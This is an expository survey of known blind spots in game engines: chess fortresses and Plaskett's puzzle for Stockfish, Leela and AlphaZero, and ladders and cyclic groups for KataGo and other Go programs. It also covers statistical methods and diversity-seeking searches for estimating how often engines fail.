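In a 1970 game against Arshak Petrosian, László Hazai, playing Black, was strategically lost and offered his queen. Petrosian took it with his knight, and Hazai recaptured with a pawn. White was then far ahead in material, but Black could close the last way in by giving up a pawn on the right-hand side. Rybka's evaluation of the closed position stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20.

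White could have won by declining the queen and manoeuvring the king and knight to win the pawn on a5. Guid and Bratko report that every leading program of the time took the queen. Taking it is a blunder by the strict definition because it turns a win into a draw, and the position comes from a real game.

A winning position can also have a flat evaluation. In one of the textbook's examples, White seems to face a fortress but can break through by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. On its normal settings, Rybka didn't recommend the first sacrifice at any depth up to 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice ranked first from depth 17. Its score had started low and risen steadily, while the scores of the other moves stayed flat. They therefore suggest examining all the moves when the main line stops improving, and giving more time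 to any move whose score is still rising. Their computer took less than ten seconds to score every move to depth 12.

The method can also raise false alarms, because an evaluation that doesn't measure progress can stay flat in a won position. Guid and Bratko describe an older version of Rybka that had to checkmate a lone king with a king and rook. From depth 4 onward, it gave every winning position the same score of 4.92. When it searched ten half-moves ahead against perfect defence, it failed to win 19 of 100 games within fifty moves.

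Guid and Bratko didn't test a matching set of winning positions, so their results don't show how often the method would mistake a win for a fortress. The method also suits engines that score in pawns better than engines that report an expected result. Leela's evaluation of an easily won position may already be close to 1, which leaves little room for it to rise. But the method doesn't need a stronger engine, so it could filter game databases for possible fortresses with little compute.

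### Tests on sets of fortresses

The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested Leela on fortresses in his 2021 paper *Chess fortresses*, which Zahavy and colleagues summarise. He collected known examples and altered them by adding or removing pieces. Even the best of the Leela networks he tried failed to solve all of them with a million visits. In many of the failures the search had hardly explored the right move. In other cases Leela chose the right move but its evaluation of the position was wrong. The results improved when he considered several of Leela's top moves and guided it through the stages of the solution.

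Such alterations need careful checking, because one piece can change the result. In a variant of Penrose's second position, White draws because Black's pieces trap their own king. With one fewer bishop, Black wins, because another bishop then has room to move aside and let the king escape.

Zahavy and colleagues used some of Steingrimsson's positions in two test sets. In the Penrose set, the engine has to evaluate each position as a White win, a Black win or a draw. It solves a position if its value after the search is within 0.25 of the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Challenge set, it has to find every move of a solution. The reduced-scale AlphaZero that solved only 3.64% of the Penrose set with a million visits solved 11.76% of the Challenge set.

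These percentages correspond to 2 out of 55 and 2 out of 17 puzzles, but the paper gives the set sizes as 53 and 15, and its appendix lists that many positions. The discrepancy hardly matters, since AlphaZero apparently solved two puzzles in each set.

The amount of training matters much more. The 3.64% comes from a version of AlphaZero that trained for less than a day. The full version trained for about a week and solved 40.9% of the Penrose set with the same million visits. The appendix compares AlphaZero with two versions of Stockfish and with Crystal, Joseph Ellis's Stockfish derivative, which has code for detecting fortresses and skips fewer moves. The comparison doesn't include Leela.

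In the table, a short search means two minutes per move, or a million visits for AlphaZero. A long search means 20 minutes, or 100 million visits.

| Engine | Penrose set, short search | Penrose set, long search | Challenge set, short search | Challenge set, long search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% | 34.7% | 46.7% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% | 51.8% | 53.3% |
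| AlphaZero, full training | 40.9% | 45.3% | 28.9% | 30.0% |

Crystal's advantage over Stockfish 15 on the Penrose set was 12 percentage points in the short search but only 2 points, or about one position, in the long one. AlphaZero gained little on the Penrose set from a hundred times as many visits, but the same increase raised its score from 32.4% to 66.0% on a separate set of 200 hard puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts. This fits the explanation that fortresses mainly expose errors in the network's evaluation, which more search does little to correct.

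A high score on the Penrose set wouldn't prove that an engine can distinguish a fortress from a winning position. According to the listed solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would score 87%, well above all four engines. The engines' scores do show that they overlook draws.

The positions are also closely related. Twenty-nine are versions of Penrose's two positions, and another 18 are versions of six blocked positions, so one weakness can account for many of the failures. Some of the positions could not arise in a game because they contain too many bishops.

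### Plaskett's puzzle

Other composed positions are hard because the solution starts with moves that look bad. Gijs van Breukelen composed one of the most famous in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material but can force checkmate with a long sequence that includes giving up a knight. Black's best defence includes promoting pawns to knights instead of queens.

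Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela. In the original, Black can escape the checkmate, although White still wins, so they also used a corrected version with one black knight on a different square. On the corrected version, Stockfish found a forced mate in 15 at a nominal depth of 37, after searching 1.9 billion positions in about 24 minutes.

The mate is only about 30 half-moves long. Stockfish needed the extra depth because it searches moves late in its list less deeply, and Maharaj and colleagues think it probably put a key sacrifice near the end. On the original version at depth 30, the winning first move wasn't among Stockfish's top five.

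Leela didn't find the mate in 60 million visits. It spent 92.5% of them on a knight capture, Nxe3, and only 7.4% on the winning check, Nf6+. Its priors were 15.8% for the capture and 7.4% for the check, so if it had evaluated the two moves as equally good, it would have divided its visits between them about two to one. The actual ratio was more than twelve to one, so its evaluations must have contributed more to the imbalance than the priors did. White remains behind in material until the mate appears, so the winning line looks bad when Leela has searched only part of it.

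Maharaj and colleagues name a third move, promoting a pawn to a rook, as Leela's first choice because it had the highest evaluation. But Leela normally plays the move with the most visits, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, and here that was the knight capture. The promotion can't have received more than about 0.1% of the visits, so its evaluation comes from a comparatively small search.

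When the researchers played the winning first move for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million visits. Stockfish needed about 500 million positions from the same point. Leela's network often gives it this advantage by letting it ignore most bad moves, but here Leela also ignored the winning first move.

Leela may have been closer to solving the puzzle than the result suggests. It had already spent about 4.4 million visits on the winning move. If the move had kept receiving the same share of visits, it would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million total visits. This assumes that the search after Nf6+ would proceed the same way inside the larger tree. However, the researchers estimate that Leela had already had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, relative to what a major engine tournament would allow.

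One puzzle can't establish which engine is better at puzzles in general, and Maharaj and colleagues call for a larger set. Zahavy and colleagues' Challenge set includes the original, flawed version of the puzzle.

### Whether these positions matter in play

However, people composed many of these positions specifically to fool computers. The Penrose position needs three dark-squared bishops, so Black must have promoted two pawns to bishops when queens would almost always have been better. An engine that misjudges it has a gap in its evaluation, but that gap would probably never make it lose a game.

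Some of the other positions are much more natural. At least five of the 15 Challenge positions come from games, including Petrosian against Hazai and a 1998 game between the grandmasters Veselin Topalov and Alexei Shirov. The Penrose set includes the position from Petrosian's game both before and after he took the queen. But the researchers chose these games because they were difficult, so the games don't show how common such positions are.

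Nobody appears to have published a count of how often fortresses arise in ordinary play. Guid and Bratko say that fortresses typically occur with few pieces left, so tablebases could help. A researcher could take game positions with up to seven pieces, select those that an engine rates as clearly winning but the tablebase lists as draws, and check how many are fortresses. Haque and colleagues found errors by Leela in such small endings, but they didn't count fortresses separately. Fortresses with more pieces would need another method. Losing players have good reason to aim for a fortress, as Hazai did, so fortresses may be more common in bad positions than in a strong engine's self-play.

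The other part of the objection is that a wrong score may not lead to a wrong move. This is often true once the fortress is complete. The stronger side can shuffle pieces for fifty moves and still draw, so the engine's wrong score doesn't change the result. But the engine can lose if it takes risks to avoid the draw, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

The decision to enter or build a fortress is where a misjudgement is more likely to cost something. Petrosian's capture gave away a win. In a position by William Rudolph, which Zahavy and colleagues list as coming from a game, the error runs the other way. Black has two rooks and a bishop against White's two bishops, and each side has eight pawns. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* gives the only way to draw:

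1. White sacrifices a bishop with Ba4+, and the black king takes it.
2. White's pawns advance one after another with b3+, c4+, d5+ and e6+. Each move gives check, so Black has no time to break up the pawns. The king's retreat ends with the capture of White's other bishop.
3. White plays f5. All eight white pawns now directly face black pawns, and Black's rooks and bishop have no way through.

White has given up both bishops for a draw. ChessBase says that engines play a different first move and lose. A human can find the plan by picturing the final wall of pawns and working backwards, but an engine searching forward from the bishop sacrifice first reaches positions where White has lost more material. The article shows that engines can choose the wrong move as well as give the wrong score, but its claim about engines is general, so it is weaker evidence than a test with named versions and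 search times.

### Current engines

Nobody appears to have published a test of 2025 or 2026 versions of Stockfish or Leela on these sets. The newest version of Stockfish in Zahavy and colleagues' comparison was Stockfish 15. Stockfish 19 has since replaced it, and Leela now uses transformer networks. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, using one of these newer networks, finished ahead of Stockfish and the other entrants in several elite tournaments. Those results measure strength over whole games, not how well the network evaluates fortresses.

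Engine developers also have little incentive to fix the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *generalisation isn't actually that important* argues that fortress detection has not been worth the added complexity in Stockfish, and that someone could probably build a version that handled fortresses but played slightly worse overall. The reply is that special code for fortresses would leave a deeper problem, because the engine would still evaluate positions piecemeal, whereas a human sees the whole plan. Crystal's results don't settle this, because the engine differs from Stockfish in its search as well as its fortress code.

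Testing each current engine on the whole Penrose set would take less than 18 hours at 20 minutes per position. The test should record the chosen move as well as the score, and include enough similar-looking wins that an engine can't do well by scoring every position as a draw.

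## Ladders and cyclic groups in Go

Testers can deliberately build positions around two known weaknesses of Go engines, ladders and cyclic groups. In a ladder, one side chases a group across the board, and distant stones determine whether the group escapes. A cyclic group is a closed loop of stones.

### How a ladder works

In this position, X is Black, O is White, and Black is to move. Points a and b are empty. Column labels on Go boards skip the letter I.

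```
9  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  a  .  .
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  X  O  .  .  .  b  .  .
2  .  .  X  X  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H  J
```

1. Black plays C4. The white stone now has one liberty, which Go players call being in atari, and White extends to it at D3.
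2. White's group has liberties at D4 and E3. Black takes E3 and White extends to D4.
3. The liberties are now D5 and E4. Black takes D5 and White extends to E4. The end of the white group now looks as it did at the start of step 2, but one point further up and to the right.
4. The pattern repeats until White reaches J8, at the edge. Black then plays J9 and captures twelve stones on the 23rd move.

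If White has an extra stone at a, White's extension to G6 on the fourteenth move connects to it and gives the group three liberties. Black can no longer put the group in atari, and the chase has left Black with a string of weak stones. If the extra stone is at b instead, it is off the path and Black captures the group as before. The position of this one stone therefore determines whether C4 is a good move or a bad one.

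A person can read this ladder easily because each side has only one sensible move at a time. From the same corner of a 19×19 board, the chase would take 63 moves, and a stone near the opposite corner could reverse the result.

### Why engines learn ladders slowly

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 100 ladder scenarios and tested their engine on them throughout training. The mistake rate fluctuated widely. It generally fell while the learning rate (the size of the training adjustments) stayed fixed, rose when they reduced the learning rate, and then fell again. The engine still made mistakes late in a run of about 20 million self-play games. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally helped but did not eliminate the mistakes.

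An early version of the engine won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, so match results gave little sign of the problem. Its estimated chance of winning did drop suddenly in some of those games. Tian and colleagues attribute such drops to weaknesses like ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep their advantage.

They suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases. Facebook AI (2019), announcing the work, adds that each additional ladder length probably needs extra training. If so, an engine might handle a ten-move ladder but fail when the same ladder runs to twenty moves.

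Long forced sequences are also hard for search, because it has to find every correct move in a row. If it followed each correct move with a probability of 95%, it would follow all 62 moves after the first in the 19×19 ladder only about 4% of the time. Real MCTS adjusts as it learns, so this exaggerates the problem, but it shows why a sequence with almost no branches can still be hard for a search that samples moves.

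Players of Leela Zero found similar failures. The forum post *How LZ reads out ladders* describes a test of seven Leela Zero networks on four positions, with 2,000 visits each. An early network, already strong enough to challenge dan-level amateurs, failed on two of the positions. It searched the ladder, but in many of its lines the chasing side gave atari from the wrong direction.

In another thread, *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), Leela Zero plays a "ladder breaker" that doesn't break the ladder. One member suggests that the network had learned what a ladder breaker looks like without working out whether it succeeds. Another thinks the consequences were beyond the range of the shallow network. Someone later proposed mutual blindness, in which neither copy of the engine can tell whether the ladder works, so they never play it out and the network never learns. These are players' guesses about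 a few games, but self-play can confirm any shared error through this kind of mutual blindness.

### KataGo's ladder inputs

KataGo calculates ladders with ordinary code and gives the network the results. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists four maps of the board that encode them. Three mark the stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, one each for the current position and the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks moves that would catch an enemy group in a ladder. According to a forum discussion, *Leela Zero progress thread*, the earlier AlphaGo Master also had ladder inputs, but AlphaGo Zero dropped them.

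Wu also trained a version of KataGo without these maps. It ended up 161 Elo weaker for the same amount of computation, and the full version reached the weaker version's final strength in about two-thirds of the training. But the weaker version also lacked two small endgame shortcuts and the inputs for liberties and safe territory, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder inputs.

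*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the ladder problem as solved in KataGo. The other engines made ladder mistakes even with thousands of visits per move. Someone testing for these mistakes today would therefore learn more from an engine without KataGo's ladder inputs, or from KataGo positions in which a ladder appears only several moves later. The inputs describe ladders on the current board, so they can't help with a future ladder until KataGo's search reaches a position where it appears.

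### How a loop gets captured

This small position shows the geometry of a cyclic group. It is part of a larger board, and White's outer stones are safe. There is a black stone at point a.

```
O  O  O  O  O  O  O
O  a  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  .  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  O  O  O  O  O  O
```

Black's sixteen stones form a closed loop whose only liberty is the empty point inside. White can capture the whole loop by playing there. If it is Black's turn, Black can play there first and capture the eight white stones inside. Black loses the loop by playing anywhere else, unless the move forces White to answer.

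If the stone at a is white instead of black, the only important difference is that the loop is open. The remaining fifteen black stones are still connected around the rest of the loop and have the same single liberty. The best move for either side is also the same, so a player would treat the two boards alike.

In real games the loop is larger and the danger develops slowly. FAR AI, the research group that ran much of the project, follows one game in *Game analysis*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move against a program trained to beat it.

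- By move 9, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%, which was reasonable because White had played poorly.
- On move 20, White began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead.
- From move 74, White used them to begin an encirclement. Black's stones around the square joined into a loop, and over more than 100 moves White surrounded the loop from outside.
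- Until White played move 189 of the game, Black could have saved the loop with a simple move and won by a huge margin. FAR AI's expert thinks that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found it.
- KataGo played elsewhere. White won by 83.5 points.

Completing the loop is not always a mistake. In one game that a human expert won with the same strategy, completing the loop was KataGo's best move. KataGo blundered later, when it failed to defend the group.

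KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The estimate can also fall and recover before then. In another of FAR AI's games, with 4,096 visits per move, it fell from 91% on move 248 to below 1% on move 250, and was above 99% again by move 254. It fell and recovered once more, then fell for the last time on move 272, just before White lost the group.

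KataGo's inputs may partly explain why the warning comes late. Wu's original design marks stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network receives an exact count only when a group is close to capture. For groups with four or more, it has to compute the number itself. This explanation is inferred from the design, and nobody has shown that the inputs cause the sudden drops.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. CHAI reports a similar blind spot in ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the closed-source engine Fine Art, and people have used the same approach against Sai.

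### Why the engine thinks the loop is safe

*Adversarial Policies* reports David Wu's hypothesis that the network counts some liberties more than once. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one short step at a time. Suppose each stone in a chain adds its own liberties to a running count and passes the total along. The count stops at the end of an open chain, but in a loop it can return to where it started, and the network may have no mechanism for excluding liberties it has already counted.

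In a loop of sixteen stones with four liberties, for example, the count would reach four after one circuit, eight after two and twelve after three. A 40-block network of KataGo's design has about 80 steps for passing information to a neighbour, enough for five circuits. The real calculation is certainly messier, but overcounting errs in the right direction, because it makes the group look safer than it is.

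Eyes can cause similar trouble. A false eye looks like an eye but normally gives no protection, because the opponent can capture some of the stones around it separately. If those stones also connect the long way round a loop, the opponent can't separate them and the eye may be real. When Wu selected cyclic positions for KataGo's training, he added versions with different numbers of liberties and of these eyes. So an engine could misjudge a loop in either direction, although the known losses come from rating it too highly.

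The other explanation is that large loops are very uncommon in normal play, so an engine loses little by evaluating them badly. The trained opponent provides some evidence that lack of practice matters. It learned to evaluate these positions by playing thousands of them, and its estimates during the games changed much more slowly than KataGo's. Its network came from a similar training process, so networks of this kind can do better when they see enough loops. Even so, in four of ten games that it lost, it let KataGo save a loop that it could have captured immediately or on its next turn with correct play.

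KataGo also got better at these positions after its developers started a small share of self-play games from them. Rarity alone doesn't explain why the network made this particular mistake, but it could explain why training didn't correct the double counting. A simple counting method would work in nearly every self-play game, so there would be little pressure to learn a more complicated one that also handles loops.

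Convolutions alone don't easily explain the weakness, because the transformer engine that the same research team later trained also had it, and a transformer doesn't have to pass information from point to point. The transformer might have learned a similar counting shortcut in another way, or the lack of examples might be the more important cause.

### What KataGo's activations show

*Adversarial Policies* uses pairs of boards like the small example above to test whether the loop itself causes the misjudgement. One pair was built by hand, another came from a real game, and a third was adapted from a game against the trained opponent. Within each pair, the researchers opened the loop by recolouring one stone, swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones or moving a stone by one point, while keeping the status of every group and the best moves the same.

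In both the hand-built pair and the pair from the real game, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is the best evidence that the loop matters, because the two boards in each pair contain the same surrounded stones and the same shortage of liberties, so a general difficulty with large fights should have affected both.

The researchers then compared activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every point on the board. They used nine versions of KataGo without search, two of which had trained on cyclic positions. On the real-game position, the versions differed little in about the first eleven layers, but the newer of the two retrained versions clearly differed from the others at around layers 16 to 22.

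In layer 26, the most revealing layer, two or three of the 256 channels, each a separate map of the board, differed across the whole board between the original and retrained networks. The same channels also stood out when the researchers kept the original network and opened the loop. The contrast was fainter for a loop that was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control pair where the loop was open on both boards.

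These channels therefore respond to something closely related to the loop, but the error may begin elsewhere. The researchers point out that other layers start to differ earlier. The experiment also involved only a few positions and compared activations without altering them. A more direct test would be to replace the values in those channels with the values from the open-loop board and check whether KataGo's evaluation changed.

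Another way to test Wu's hypothesis is to find the layer where the double counting first appears for loops of different sizes. Information needs more steps to travel round a larger loop, so the layer should be later for larger loops. If it were the same for every size, the network would probably be using some other method.

Engines may also misjudge the liberties of groups that don't form loops. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero's network, points to positions in which Leela Zero can't tell when a large group is in atari. It would be useful to know whether the same channels respond in both cases.

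### A billion visits and the wrong move

More search often finds the right move in cyclic positions, but not always. In *Adversarial Policies*, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits per move. In each, he looked for KataGo's last chance to win and chose positions where right and wrong moves had fairly clear consequences. KataGo then searched these positions again with more visits.

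The researchers also examined six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the deciding mistake. The table shows the number of positions in each group. An inconclusive move postpones the decision, for example by making a threat that White must answer.

| Visits | Winning move, first ten | Inconclusive, first ten | Losing move, first ten | Winning move, other six |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
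| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

At 500,000 visits, KataGo still got one of the six positions wrong. It also got that position wrong at a million visits, but got it right at 2.5 million.

The billion-visit test used harder positions, taken from five randomly chosen games that a more fully trained opponent had won against KataGo at a million visits per move. The researchers again found KataGo's last chance to avoid losing in each game. They gave KataGo a billion visits, about a hundred times as many as engines use in typical computer tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five positions.

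The selection of positions makes this result easy to overstate. They all come from games that KataGo lost, at moments when a million-visit search had already failed. The opponent had also trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, which favoured traps that take more search to uncover. Even among positions selected this way, five failures out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 50%.

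The expert's analysis also serves as the answer key, since no solver proved which moves won. According to FAR AI's records, KataGo lost the five games by between 97.5 and 189.5 points. Something decisive clearly happened, but the records aren't proof that the recommended moves would have saved those games.

In other games, the traps were deeper when KataGo searched more. In 25 of the opponent's wins against lower-search KataGo, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. A search that large can easily look eight moves ahead, but KataGo has many other moves to consider, some of which delay the capture. Its network also keeps rating the group as safe until the capture is close, so the search gets little guidance toward the line that refutes KataGo's move.

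### Other families, and positions that are hard for everyone

An appendix to *Adversarial Policies*, based largely on discussions with David Wu, lists further failures of Go engines.

- Engines sometimes miss that a very large group is one or two moves from capture, even without a loop. The known examples were slightly unusual, but an intermediate player would judge them correctly. KataGo reduces the problem with its liberty inputs.
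- Some openings are extremely complicated, especially variations of a corner sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. A player who misses certain unusual moves falls behind. Wu added a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training, and other engines still play some of them badly.
- In Mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Engines don't normally train against this, but they have most of the game to stumble on a good move that breaks the symmetry, so it works only occasionally.

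The trained opponent also exploited the liberty problem earlier in its training. It led KataGo to form a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo would sometimes fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and the opponent would capture everything. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

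These families differ in how hard they are for people. Beginners learn ladders early, and an intermediate player can count the liberties of a large group. The Flying Dagger openings are also hard for people, so an engine's mistake there is better evidence of limited strength than of a blind spot.

Like openings, hard life-and-death problems, in which a player must work out whether a group can survive, can be poor test positions. Shih and Wu note that AlphaZero-style programs have not definitively solved a problem from the Hatsuyoron, a classical Japanese collection. If neither engines nor experts have found the solution, a tester can't establish that an engine is wrong. The 83 other problems that Shih and Wu's solvers answer exactly on the full board would make a better test set.

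A position exposes an engine-specific weakness if players far below the engine's normal strength reliably solve it. In FAR AI's first game, a near-beginner might have found the saving move. But only an expert has analyzed the cyclic positions that the engine still gets wrong after a billion visits, and an ordinary amateur might fail them too. Giving amateurs these positions without any hint that something is wrong would show how often they choose the right move.

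### Building variants

Ladders are the easier family to vary because the tester can always recalculate the answer. A ladder has so few sensible moves that a short program can follow the chase to the end. The tester can move the starting point to make the ladder longer or shorter, and slide one distant stone across its path. If the engine learned ladders length by length, its errors should increase with length. If it only recognises the look of a ladder breaker, it should fail when a stone is near the path but doesn't affect the ladder.

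A cyclic group needs more care, because moving or resizing it usually changes its liberties. Suppose Black's loop has L liberties, and the weakest white group whose capture would save it has M. If the groups share no liberties and have no eyes, the result depends only on these two numbers and whose turn it is. If White moves first, White captures the loop when L ≤ M. If Black moves first, Black must act at once when L = M, but can play one move elsewhere and still save the loop when L = M + 1. Adding one liberty to the loop gives a pair of boards with different right answers, and opening the loop gives another pair with the same right answer.

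The tester can vary one feature at a time and check the count after each change:

1. Shift the loop towards the centre or the edge. After KataGo trained on cyclic positions, the opponent also had to train further before it could win regularly again, and in one published win its loop lay at the middle of a side instead of in a corner. This suggests that location matters.
2. Rotate or reflect the whole board. KataGo's default settings average the network's priors over these symmetries, so the test may reveal little.
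3. Enlarge or shrink the loop, adding or removing outside liberties to keep L constant. The trained opponent built loops and won only on boards of 12×12 or larger, which may mean that small loops are easier for KataGo or simply that a small board leaves no room for the trap.
4. Change the stones inside, for instance by replacing a square of four with a longer group, without giving it an extra eye.

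Starting from a recorded game that already contains a loop keeps the rest of the board realistic. As with the fortresses, many failures derived from one original game may share a single cause.

Such a set would be especially useful for testing KataGo's newest networks. The tests in *Adversarial Policies* and its 2024 follow-up include no network newer than May 2024, so they don't show how the networks of 2025 and 2026, including the new transformers, handle loops or ladders. Researchers could learn much of this without training a new opponent by running each network on the paired boards, first with no search and then with a few thousand visits.

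## Estimating how common and how varied the blunders are

Finding a blunder shows that the engine makes such mistakes but not how often, because a good search concentrates on positions where failure is likely. The number of blunders found also doesn't show how many different weaknesses the engine has, because a hundred blunders can have the same cause.

### Three measures of failure

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

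- **Failures per sampled position.** The tester draws positions at random from a stated source, such as middlegames from master games, and divides the number of failures by the number of positions. This estimates how common failures are, but only for that source.
- **Games with at least one failure.** The tester tries many altered versions of a game's positions and counts the game once if any version fails. The success rates that Lan and colleagues report for added stones are of this kind.
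- **Failures per engine query.** The tester divides the failures by the number of times the search ran the engine. When the search chooses its own positions, this measures how efficient the search is.

The share of games can be high even when failures are extremely rare. An average game in Lan and colleagues' test has about 600,000 altered positions, so a single failure among them is a rate of 1.7 per million. If each altered position failed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in a game would be

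1 − (1 − p)^600,000

When p is 2.9 per million, this equals 82%, the share of games in which the program could make KataGo's network play a clearly losing move. At a tenth of that rate the share would be 16%, and at ten times the rate it would be almost 100%. Real failures probably cluster in certain games, so the true rate could be much higher than 2.9 per million. It can't be much lower than 1.4 per million, which is the rate if each game in which the program succeeded contained exactly one failure.

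The share of games in which a search finds a blunder is no longer useful for comparing engines when it is near 100%. Lan and colleagues' program found a misjudgement of at least 0.5 in every game for three of the four networks, but it tried an average of 11,108 positions per game for ELF OpenGo, 6,152 for KataGo and 40 for CGI.

### What a sample without failures shows

If a random sample contains no failures, the rate may still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the tester draws n independent positions. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

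p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 400,000 positions, the limit is about 7.5 per million. Fluri and colleagues got a result of this kind in their colour-mirroring check on Leela, where they found no gap above 0.75.

The limit applies to large contradictions between mirrored boards, which are only one sign of a misjudgement. If the check detected one in ten serious misjudgements, the limit for serious misjudgements would be 75 per million. Even at 7.5 per million, an engine that chooses 40 moves per game would fail in about one game in 3,300. Lowering the limit to one per million would take three million positions, or 2.4 billion visits at two evaluations per position and 400 visits per evaluation.

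A search that finds a few failures gives a range for the failure rate instead of a limit. In Fluri and colleagues' random search of 50,000 synthetic boards, about five had a gap above 0.75. The 95% interval for five events is 1.6 to 11.7, which gives a rate of roughly 30 to 230 per million such boards. In one run of their genetic search, 0.2% of the boards had gaps this large, or 2,000 per million. But the algorithm bred those boards for large gaps, so this isn't an estimate of the rate on random boards.

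### Positions from the same game

These formulas assume that the positions are independent, but positions from the same game are not. If an engine wrongly treats a group of stones as safe and the group stays on the board for 50 moves, a tester could record the same mistake 50 times. Altered versions of one position are even less independent, because adding a useless stone at either of two neighbouring points may well cause the same failure.

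Statisticians correct for such overlap with an effective sample size. If each game supplies m positions and ρ is the correlation between failures within a game, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 400,000 positions came from 40,000 games, ten from each, and none failed. With ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size would be about 143,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 7.5 to about 21 per million. If all ten positions from a game always failed or passed together, the limit would be 75 per million.

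The simplest remedy is to take one position from each game. Otherwise the tester can count each game as one observation and calculate the uncertainty from the number of games. Lan and colleagues' 82% comes from 99 games, so its 95% interval is roughly 73% to 88%, however many altered positions the program tried in each game.

### Many failures with one cause

A search that only maximises the engine's error tends to stay near positions where the engine has already blundered, because small changes to them easily produce more blunders. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that testers should look for varied and informative failures instead of as many as possible.

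A practical way to group failures by cause is to experiment with changes to each position and put two failures in the same group if the same kind of change fixes both. In Go, the tester can hide the move history or open a loop of stones without changing who should win. In either game, the tester can play the right move for the engine and see whether the engine then evaluates the position correctly. If it does, it had probably overlooked the move; otherwise, its evaluation is at fault.

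The groups also give some idea of how many weaknesses remain unseen. Suppose a tester draws 100 failures at random and sorts them into 12 groups, four of which contain only one failure. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new group is then 4/100, or 4%. The method doesn't work for failures from a genetic search, because they aren't a random sample.

### Keeping the worst failure of each kind

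Quality-diversity search is a family of evolutionary algorithms that collect many different solutions instead of a single best one. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides its archive of solutions into cells according to chosen features. When used to find failures, it keeps the worst failure found so far for each cell.

1. The tester chooses the features and divides each into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell.
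2. The algorithm generates some starting positions, measures how badly the engine does on each, and places them in their cells.
3. It picks a position from the archive at random and changes it slightly.
4. It measures the engine's error on the new position and works out which cell it belongs to.
5. If the cell is empty, or the new error is larger than that of the position already there, the new position goes into the cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
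6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the computing budget runs out.

An ordinary genetic search makes all positions compete. If it has already found many corner loops with an error of 0.9, it will probably drop a central loop with an error of 0.6. MAP-Elites keeps the central loop if location is one of the features, and can then develop it into a worse failure.

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random testing on three simulated tasks, using 5,000 tests each. In the spacecraft-landing task, MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures and filled nearly three times as many cells with them. In the walking-robot task, it found 30% more failures but didn't fill significantly more cells.

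The landing results also show that different filled cells may reflect the same weakness. The features were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. MAP-Elites found failures across many values of these features, but the final states of the failed landings were up to 30% closer together than in random testing. The researchers think the spacecraft touched down in various places and then hit the same edge of the landscape.

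### MADRID and simulated football

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to a game-playing system. Its method, MADRID, looks for starting positions in an 11-a-side football simulator that cause the program TiZero to make mistakes. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the strongest program for that game at the time.

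Each starting position consists of the coordinates of the ball and the 20 players other than the goalkeepers. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's location, separately for each of 51 reference players (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots), which makes 8,160 cells in total. MADRID changes a position by adding random noise to the coordinates.

The measure of error is regret, the difference between what the best possible player would achieve and what the target achieves. Nobody knows the best possible play, so MADRID substitutes a reference player R for it. If T is TiZero and V(A,B) is the average result for A when it plays B from the given position, then

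estimated regret = V(R,T) − V(T,T)

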